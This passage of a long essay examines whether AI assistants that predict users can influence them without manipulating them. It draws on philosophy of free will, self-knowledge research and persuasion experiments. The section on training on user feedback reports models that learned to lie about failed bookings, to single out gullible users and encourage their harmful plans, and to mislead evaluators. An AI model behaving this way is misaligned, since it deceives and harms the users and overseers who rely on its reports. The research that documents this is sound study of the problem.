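Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes. If a friend is certain that Alice will refuse a bribe because she is honest, his certainty doesn't make the refusal less hers, and may even be a sign that it comes from her character. On this view, Byrnes is right that the everyday picture is confused, but people can do without the confused part.

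Several of Byrnes's readers say something similar, and he accepts that well-defined ideas may overlap with the everyday one. He recalls that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a compatibilist account of free will in a 1984 book, then wondered in a new 2015 preface whether abandoning the term would have been better. The dispute is therefore about whether a compatibilist replacement can still distinguish advice from manipulation.

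The best-known candidate comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Ted Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's will as the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. An unwilling addict takes the drug because of a craving he wants to resist, so his will is not free. Alice is in a similar position whenever she gives in to such a craving. Frankfurt's account works even if the assistant can predict both desires and which one she will act on.

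By Frankfurt's standard, the story about Alice's father leaves her will freer, because it makes her act on her concern for her health, which is the desire she wanted to act on when she set the rule. Several accounts of manipulation nevertheless condemn the story.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at the process that leads to an action. They argue that a person is responsible for what she does if the process is her own and responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, she must recognise good reasons in a pattern that makes sense across a range of imagined situations, and in at least one of them she must act on a good reason to do otherwise. An addict who would take the drug whatever the consequences fails this condition.

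Their account is about moral responsibility, but someone could adapt it to judge single messages. Suppose Alice's blood results are poor, and the story makes her cancel 95% of the time when she reads it at half past ten. If it would still make her cancel 93% of the time with excellent results, its effect would barely depend on her health risk. At lunch, the figures might be 70% with poor results and 15% with excellent ones, which would show that she was weighing the story against her actual health. These numbers are invented, but an assistant with a good user model could estimate real ones. A better model would give more accurate estimates, so on this account better prediction makes manipulation easier to identify.

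The adapted test would not detect an assistant that steers Alice by choosing which true things to tell her, because she may respond sensibly to each reason she hears without ever hearing the reasons it leaves out.

### When the assistant engineered the endorsement

Suppose the assistant soothes Alice's worries for a year, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, until they are gone. She now wants burgers, is glad that she wants them, and thanks the assistant for the change.

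Before that year, her cravings conflicted with her wish to resist them. That conflict is now gone, so by Frankfurt's original standard her will is freer. *It's Easy Being Free*, a critical discussion of such accounts, considers a person who could end a similar conflict through therapy, by bringing the desires she acts on into line with the ones she wants to act on. The assistant instead left the craving alone and removed the wish to resist it. A standard that checks only whether the two levels of desire match can't distinguish these changes.

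Scanlon, also a philosopher, notes that Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her desires. This doesn't help, because a year of skilful soothing could make Alice wholehearted too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence and held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for what she then does. Cyr's *Carving a Life From Legacy* (2018) uses science fiction examples to argue that manipulation does not undermine accounts of freedom like Frankfurt's.

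They may be right that the new Alice orders her burger freely, and plausibly a waiter should bring it. But the assistant could still have wronged her by making her who she is, and an account of whether she acts freely now isn't meant to settle whether it did.

Fischer and Ravizza can say more because they consider how Alice came to choose as she does. If the soothing has left her unable to take bad medical news seriously, she no longer responds to an important class of reasons, and the assistant has damaged her judgement. If she can still take it seriously but gives it less weight, the answer depends on whether the process behind her choices is her own. They say it becomes hers when she sees herself as the source of her actions and a fair target of praise and blame for them, and appropriately bases this view of herself on her evidence. The evidence condition rules out a view that somebody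 implanted electronically.

A year of conversation differs from both an implant and an ordinary upbringing. To decide whether Alice formed her view of herself appropriately, someone would already have to know which of the assistant's remarks were fair. So although the compatibilists answer Byrnes's claim that causes leave no room for a person's own choices, they still need the distinction between good and bad influence that he was looking for.

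### Definitions that survive better prediction

To answer Byrnes, a definition of manipulation must give the same results as the predictor improves. Given the same conversation, a system that knew ten times as much about the causes of Alice's choices should still classify the same remarks as manipulative, unless it had learned something new about the remarks themselves. The definition must also get clear cases right, because "all influence is manipulation" and "no influence is manipulation" would both give constant results. It should classify telling someone that the gin bottle contains petrol as counsel and brainwashing as manipulation.

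Some existing accounts of manipulation still work fairly well when responses can be predicted. The hidden-influence account, for example, depends on whether Alice knows why she is hearing a story tonight, not on how far back anyone can trace her desires. But if the assistant can predict that she will cancel even after it explains its reasons, this account permits steering that many people would still object to.

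One of Byrnes's readers proposes checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. An AI whose goal is to get people to choose ponies will adjust its arguments until everyone does, including people who hate horses, while an AI that gives counsel will leave different people with different conclusions. Identical conclusions are a useful warning sign, and they remain one however much the AI knows about its listeners. However, the check would wrongly flag a fire warning, since everyone who hears that a building is on fire should reach the same conclusion. It would also miss an assistant that talks each user into overspending on whatever she already likes, because the users would end up with different things.

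A more elaborate proposal comes from an appendix to a report by the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. As another reader summarises it, the AI would act only if the person's future selves would on the whole approve, including the selves that would result from every other action it could take. Suppose an advert makes everyone who sees it want a world full of paperclips. The selves who saw it would approve, but most of the others would object, so the AI would not show it. Similarly, the AI would weigh the views of the Alice who had been soothed for a year alongside those of the Alices who had heard other things. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, the proposal doesn't let a single dissenting self block a change.

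It is hard to decide how much weight each future self should get. The same reader imagines an experience that would make someone care one unit more about cats, with no matching experience in favour of dogs. That person's values should move by half a unit if half of her future selves count as having had the experience, but by only a tenth if a tenth do. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how far the AI may change her. The reader expects terrible results from extremely intelligent systems if future humans are the only judges.

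Developers could already test part of Byrnes's argument on language models. They could collect conversations in which an assistant influences someone, then have models that differ in how well they predict users label each conversation as counsel or manipulation. If his argument also applies to language models, the better predictors should label more of the conversations as counsel, especially where the influence served a goal those models had learned in training. Developers would also need to compare the labels with how each model treats its own users, because a model could label other assistants' conversations correctly and still classify its own manipulation as counsel.

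## Whether AI systems know people better than people know themselves

We have so far assumed that Alice's assistant predicts her regret better than she does. Whether real systems can do this is an empirical question, and most of the studies that seem to answer it measure something else.

### Why agreement with the user is the wrong yardstick

Researchers usually test how well a system knows a person by comparing its predictions with what she says about herself. Every disagreement then counts as the system's mistake, so the test can show that the system reproduces her view of herself, but not that it knows her better than she does.

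Suppose Alice predicts on 100 evenings whether she will regret her dinner, and is right 60 times. An assistant makes the same predictions and is right 75 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 55 evenings, 45 when both are right and 10 when both are wrong. A researcher who scored the assistant against Alice's own predictions would therefore give it 55%, barely better than a coin toss. A program that copied Alice's predictions would score 100%, though it would be right about her regret only 60 times.

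A fair comparison tests the AI system's judgments and the person's own against something independent of both, such as what she later does, how her health or work turns out, or how satisfied she is after living with a choice. She also reports that satisfaction herself, but by then she is describing a current feeling rather than predicting a future one.

### What people get wrong about themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. In one demonstration, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and 40% preferred the pair on the far right while only 12% preferred the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett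 and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, using everyday theories about why anyone prefers one thing to another.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that researchers in many such experiments expected people to report an effect that only a comparison between groups could reveal. Newell and Shanks (2014) added that the shoppers may have worked from left to right, keeping each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. If so, a shopper who said she had chosen based on quality described her method correctly, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she compared the pairs.

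In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had picked it. People noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of those trials. Many justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature found only in the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness, and they later found it in choices of jam and tea at a supermarket and in answers to a survey on moral questions.

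Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps, so people may be able to learn more about their choices than they usually do. The choice between two strangers' faces also mattered little to participants, whereas someone who ordered a burger would notice if a salad arrived.

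Both lines of research are about explaining choices, which is a different skill from predicting them. Alice could be wrong about why she orders burgers and still know that she will order one on Friday. Epley and Dunning (2000) provide a better test of prediction. They asked students about an upcoming charity flower sale. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy a flower, while 83% predicted that they would buy one themselves. When the sale came, 43% did. The students' predictions were off by 40 percentage points for themselves and 13 for their peers, probably because they judged others by what people usually do and themselves by their good intentions.

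People also make mistakes about their future feelings. Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who call such predictions affective forecasts, reported with colleagues in 1998 that young academics expected to be much less happy for years if their university refused them a permanent post. Academics who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had got one. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that part of this exaggeration arises because forecasters often say how they will feel about an event, while people who have lived through it say how they feel in general. When both groups answered about the event itself, the forecasts were much closer to the reported feelings. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the exaggeration also appears in studies without this mismatch.

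One of Gilbert and Wilson's later experiments is closer to Alice's case because it tested a person's own judgement and an outside source against how much she later enjoyed the event. Women about to go on a speed date predicted how much they would enjoy it. Some had seen the man's photograph and profile, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large, so a stranger's report was a better guide than the woman's own imagination. A system with millions of users has many such reports.

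Simine Vazire asked in 2010 which traits people judge best in themselves. She checked self-ratings and ratings by friends and strangers against behaviour in laboratory tasks and test scores. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, which others can't easily see. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where vanity can bias self-ratings. All three groups judged talkativeness and similar traits about equally well.

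*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, compared people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by people who knew them. On the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use most, the average difference was only 0.038 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that everyone flatters themselves, though some people can still overrate themselves while others underrate themselves, and those errors would cancel out in the average.

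An outside predictor should therefore have its best chance of knowing a person better than they know themselves when the truth is unflattering and someone has kept a record of it. Alice's Friday dinners fit this description well, but her private worries go unrecorded unless she has told the assistant about them.

### Facebook Likes against friends

The best-known claim that computers understand people predates language models. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A statistical model predicted their scores from what they had "liked" on Facebook. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on who has more of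 a trait and who has less, and 0 would mean none.

According to Parker (2015), in *Michal Kosinski*, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. The friends and relatives judged users with a much shorter questionnaire of 10 items, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

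These results compare the computer with other people. The computer and the friends were both scored on how well they matched the volunteers' self-ratings, so neither could be rated more accurate than the volunteers themselves. If a volunteer wrongly thought of himself as hard-working, a friend who knew better would have scored lower for saying so.

Youyou and colleagues also used the computer's judgements, the friends' judgements and the self-ratings to predict 13 outcomes, including health, political attitudes and substance use. In this test the computer could beat the self-ratings, and it did on four outcomes: substance use, field of study, Facebook activity and network size. Two of those four concern behaviour on Facebook, where the computer got its data. But the result for substance use is striking, because the volunteers reported it themselves, which should have favoured their self-ratings.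 On most of the outcomes, however, people's own questionnaire answers predicted at least as well as their Likes.

### Simulating someone from an interview

Language models can use much richer information than Likes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a Big Five test and played economic games for real money. A language model read each person's interview and answered as that person. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent their own answers and choices were.

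The 2024 version of this work, based on GPT-4o, became famous for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves were two weeks later, which means the agents matched a little under 70% of answers. On the scale that produced the 85% figure, agents that knew only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70%.

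Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and also given it people's other survey answers.

| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Big Five correlation | Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
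| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of survey answers, so demographic facts barely helped the model predict individuals' answers. With both the interview and the surveys, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Much of this improvement came from sensible inferences, such as that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no boss to report on. The model still matched 67.1% of answers after the researchers removed four fifths of each interview.

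However, the interviews didn't help the model predict what people would do in the games. In one of these, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. No version of the model did better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and the model predicted that people would act more like textbook profit-maximisers than they did. The games are the part of the study closest to real conduct, and Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that sell simulations of people, though they collected the data before then.

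Even passing the 79.5% mark would not show that a system knows people better than they know themselves. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, two weeks apart, their answers will match 82% of the time, because they will give the usual answer both times in 81% of cases and the other answer both times in 1%. A system that always gave the usual answer would match theirs 90% of the time. It would score higher because it answered more consistently, but people would know their usual answers too.

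### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

The General Social Survey asks mostly about attitudes, and someone's views on religion are a good guide to her views on family. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. The researchers made digital twins of 1,784 people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

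The full twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with people's own answers, which means they account for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.080 for twins given no personal information. On a measure of how close each answer was to the person's own, the full twins scored 0.748, twins given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues also found that a full twin's answers were closer to those of a twin given no personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to copy.

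These two measures can give different results. Suppose Alice rates her sense of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and her sister rates hers at 4. If their digital twins answer 3 and 5, they rank the sisters correctly, but each answer is one point too high. Similarly, an assistant could know that Alice feels more in control than her sister does without knowing how much control either of them feels she has.

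Most of the study used GPT-4.1. Changing the settings and trying other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, never raised the average correlation above 0.232. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested newer open models, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the same group of people. Average accuracy across 17 decision tasks was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the models did no better than chance by this measure.

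Their twins also chose the sensible option too often. When a scenario offers a vaccine with a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but fewer than 10% of the twins did with each model for which Zhang and Ma give a refusal rate. An assistant with this bias would expect Alice to keep her resolutions more often than she does, repeating the mistake of the students at the flower sale instead of correcting it.

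Extra training can make a model much better at predicting people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. But when Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT. A model can evidently be good at predicting how people choose in a type of experiment without being good at predicting how one person differs from the rest.

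*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) also used Facebook data to study this question. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a user's posts and asked each model to fill in a Big Five questionnaire as that user. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did supplying more of them. The models did best with people near the middle of the scale, where a guess at the average is already close. The comparison with the Likes study is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because these models are fairly old and were not trained on thousands of other users' scores, as Youyou and colleagues' model was.

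### Predicting what someone would do in a dilemma

An assistant that acts for its user needs to know what the user would choose when two things they care about conflict. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether an LLM could predict such choices for 46 adults. An AI interviewer questioned each person for about an hour, asking ten broad questions and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Each person then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct solution, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

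GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview transcript and 0.392 with no information about the person, where 1 would be perfect. Giving the majority's answer scored 0.407. The sample was small, but large enough to make it unlikely that the interview improved the score by more than about three percentage points. A test with a newer open model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also found no overall benefit.

To find out why predictions failed, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong ones. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual answer over the alternatives. GPT-5 rarely missed or misread evidence that was there. In a separate check, Opus 5.5 read the transcripts without seeing any answers and judged which option each one favoured. Where it found relevant evidence, its pick was right 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority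 answer.

The interviews did contain some information about personality. When GPT-5 was given the follow-up questions as well as the first ten, its success rate at identifying a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but coarse personality classification, rose from 0.326 to 0.543, with two guesses per person. Its Big Five predictions hardly changed. Su and colleagues conclude that interviews like theirs reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. For example, someone can sincerely say that family comes first without saying whether she would miss her sister's birthday to finish a colleague's urgent work.

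A more capable model cannot find evidence that is missing from the transcript, so the obvious remedy is to record what people do. Park and colleagues cite early work in which a model given records of someone's everyday computer use could predict that person's later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Alice's assistant has this kind of information, but none of the interview studies tested it.

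### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Some assistants already keep notes on their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes in ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from one conversation for use in later ones. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, used European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT data, which they gave to the researchers. These contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

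ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without any user request that the researchers could detect. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found almost the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates.

Of the memories, 52% described the user's state of mind. Most of these were about desires, including goals and preferences, and fewer were about plans, emotions or beliefs. One recorded that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked.

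Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written. This is reassuring about their accuracy, but it also limits how far they could go beyond what users already know about themselves. The memory "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" records Alice's own statement. It may help the assistant remind her of something she has forgotten, but if she was wrong about herself when she said it, the memory is wrong too.

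In the remaining memories, the system went beyond the user's words. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that they liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the request could have been for a friend's playlist. Once stored as a fact, the guess could influence many later answers.

Other systems, including one used by Zhao and colleagues' agent Dawn, try to infer what users have not noticed about themselves. Raters judged the conclusions of Dawn's system to be deeper than those of an earlier method that stays closer to the observed facts (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), but less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues say that this approach can reveal things users had not realised, and it may. But a high rating shows only that an interpretation sounds right, not that it predicts anything. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students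 the same personality sketch, presenting it to each as the result of a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

### Traits, choices and a person's good

People who say that an AI "knows" someone may mean that it can describe her character, predict what she will do, or tell what would be good for her. The evidence is strongest for character. A model that has read a long interview with someone can estimate her Big Five traits fairly well. However, the tests score the model against her own self-description, and she is still more consistent with that description than the model is.

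How well an AI system predicts a person's choices depends a lot on whether the situation is familiar. If Alice has ordered a burger on 45 of the last 50 Fridays, an assistant that predicts a burger every Friday will be right about 90% of the time without any insight into her. It could easily predict her orders better than she does if she tells herself each week that this Friday will be different. In new situations, such as the dilemmas and most of the mega-study's questions, the systems tested so far have added little to what they could have guessed about anybody.

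There is hardly any direct evidence about whether a system can tell what is good for someone better than she can. None of the studies of digital twins and simulated people compared a system's advice with the person's own choice and then checked later which she was happier with. The tests of patient preference predictors don't provide this evidence either. Predicting a person's choices accurately would not be enough to show that a system knows what is good for her, because the same behaviour can reflect different wants.

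Mill's argument from knowledge is therefore stronger than the story of Alice suggested. In most of her life, Alice is still the best available source on what she wants, and an assistant that overruled her because of a personality profile would usually be relying on a guess about people like her. The argument is weaker where the assistant has a long record of repeated behaviour that Alice has a reason to avoid noticing. Her predictions about fast food deserve less deference than her views about her sister or her job. An assistant would be wrong to treat every part of its user model as equally reliable, since correctly predicting her Friday burgers is almost no evidence that it understands her family.

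### A test that could settle the question

A direct comparison would need people who had used an assistant for a long time, perhaps a year, and who agreed to let it keep full records. Every week, each user and her assistant would separately estimate the probabilities of a set of events, such as her ordering fast food on Friday, going to the gym or finishing a report on time. The researchers would keep the predictions sealed, because telling a user a forecast could change what she does. They would then check what happened using receipts, gym records and timestamps instead of asking her.

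The Brier score is a standard way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result:

score = (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Alice gives herself a 20% chance of ordering fast food, the assistant says 70%, and she orders it, her score is 0.64 and the assistant's is 0.09. If she cooks instead, she scores 0.04 and the assistant 0.49. Over hundreds of events, forecasters who are well informed and honest about their uncertainty tend to get lower average scores.

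The researchers should compare the assistant's forecasts with others besides Alice's own. Comparing them with a simple rule that repeats her past frequencies would show whether the assistant understands anything beyond her habits, and comparing them with a close friend's would show whether it does better than ordinary acquaintance. The most revealing comparison would be with Alice's forecasts after she has seen her own records. If she matches the assistant once she has seen that she ordered burgers on 45 of 50 Fridays, its advantage was a better memory, and the respectful response is to show her the records. It would make sense to say that the assistant knows her better than she knows herself only if its forecasts are still more accurate than hers. The researchers should also check whether averaging the two forecasts beats both, since Alice may know things that aren't in the assistant's record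 of the last fifty Fridays, such as her mood tonight.

Testing who knows what is good for her is harder, because nobody can observe how she would have felt about the dinner she didn't have. In a randomised test, Alice and the assistant would each predict every evening which of two dinners she would be happier with the next day. Whenever they disagreed, a coin toss would decide which one she got, and she would rate it the next morning and again a month later. If she consistently rated the assistant's picks higher than her own, that would show the assistant was better at predicting her satisfaction. The test would slightly favour Alice, because she would know when she hadn't got her own choice, and disappointment might lower those ratings. It would also need many users, because one person might disagree with her assistant on only a few dozen evenings.

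The researchers would have to report the results separately for different parts of life. They would also have to decide before starting what to do if the morning and monthly ratings conflict, since that depends partly on which of Alice's judgements should count. The method works only for small, frequent decisions. Nobody could reasonably toss a coin over whether Alice should leave her job or her partner, and she may face each of those choices only once. An assistant that succeeded in the test on dinners would therefore still have no record of success on the decisions where overruling her would matter most.

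## How far AI assistants change what people believe, choose and want

An assistant can change Alice without knowing her better than she knows herself. How much assistants change people depends on what one measures. A conversation might change Alice's *beliefs*, such as how dangerous she thinks salt is, a single *choice*, such as tonight's order, or her *lasting preferences*, so that she still wants different food next year without the assistant. One of these can change without the others. Alice could accept that salt is dangerous and still order burgers, or a well-timed story could make her skip one burger without weakening her taste for them.

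Changes in lasting preferences are the main threat to helpfulness, but nearly all the experiments measure beliefs or single choices.

### Training a model on its users' approval

In theory, a system scored on users' approval has an incentive to change the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether this kind of training teaches a language model to manipulate people. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they didn't, then repeated the cycle.

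Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage simulated users who told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. It also learned to report a booking as successful when it had failed because of an error the user could not see. When users were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and when they asked about politics, it learned to agree with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family learned similar behaviour.

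In these runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded and a few gullible. Even when just 2% were gullible, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This is direct evidence that a model can use what it knows about users to decide which ones to manipulate.

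The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, a less obvious fault. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

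Williams and colleagues' experiment involved no real users, so it measured how models behave rather than how people change. The researchers also decided what gullible users would reward. Their results show that training can produce a manipulative model if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues supplied some evidence from real people, finding that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators into accepting wrong answers.

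### What personal information adds to a good argument

If a stranger's best argument would persuade Alice as much as one based on her messages, the assistant's knowledge of her adds little to its power to persuade her. The relevant result in each persuasion experiment is therefore how much more a personalized argument persuades people than a good generic one does.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age and political leanings. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), these facts made GPT-4 more persuasive but did not help the human debaters. In the study's best-known result, the odds of agreement were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 using personal data than with human debaters, which would turn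 an even chance into about 64%. This figure combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain from personalisation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, separates the two. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so the study measured opinions, not behavior. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points on average. The table shows how much various changes added.

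| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

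The personal information included the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, and some versions added nine facts such as age and political party. No version increased persuasion by more than a point. Facts and evidence had a far larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

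Other results are mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than one well-written message for everybody. But Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more effect, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave. Measuring only how people felt about the chatbot would have exaggerated its influence on their choices.

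Knowing a person's reasons for a belief may help an AI assistant persuade them more than knowing their age does. In another experiment covered in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy theories with them and reduced their belief by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. Responding to someone's actual reasons is personal, but it is also a normal part of any good discussion.

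The best estimate from the large experiments is that personal information adds little to persuasion, but those experiments used short profiles of strangers. Alice's assistant has a year of her messages and can wait for the half hour when she is most tired. None of these studies tested a model that could choose when to try to persuade someone. Their results count against claims that a short profile makes people easy to influence, but they are weak evidence about an assistant with long-term access to its user.

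### Weeks with the same assistant

The experiments also arranged the persuasive conversations, often by paying people to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

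Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert argument, which could be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because the third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject heard more than twice as many of these arguments as the third with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, people in the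 covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

These findings are reassuring about a company that wants to change votes through an assistant people use for recipes and emails. They are less so for Alice, because her assistant already has regular chances to influence what she eats: she talks to it about food every day, and it picks the restaurants she sees. Velez and colleagues also measured opinions about one policy. They did not test how much personal information mattered, since participants in every group could bring a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used.

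In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied what information the assistant had about the user. At Google DeepMind, they had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

As the days went by, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but these feelings grew at about the same rate whether or not it knew anything about them. After the first session, people with a personalised version said they were less inclined than others to follow its advice. The version with summaries had nothing to remember yet, so people cannot have been reacting to its memory. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may be the reason. The gap later narrowed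 for people whose chatbot had a profile.

One result comes closer to a change in what people want. By the end of the week, people in two of the groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start, but people in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were not. If that discomfort lasted, it would change whom people turn to for help. But five days is too short to show whether it lasts, and the study can't show that talking to a chatbot caused it, because no group spent the week away from chatbots.

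### Believing that an AI has predicted you

An AI system might also influence a person's choice without making any argument, if she thinks it has already correctly predicted what she will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a game based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice.

The player sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

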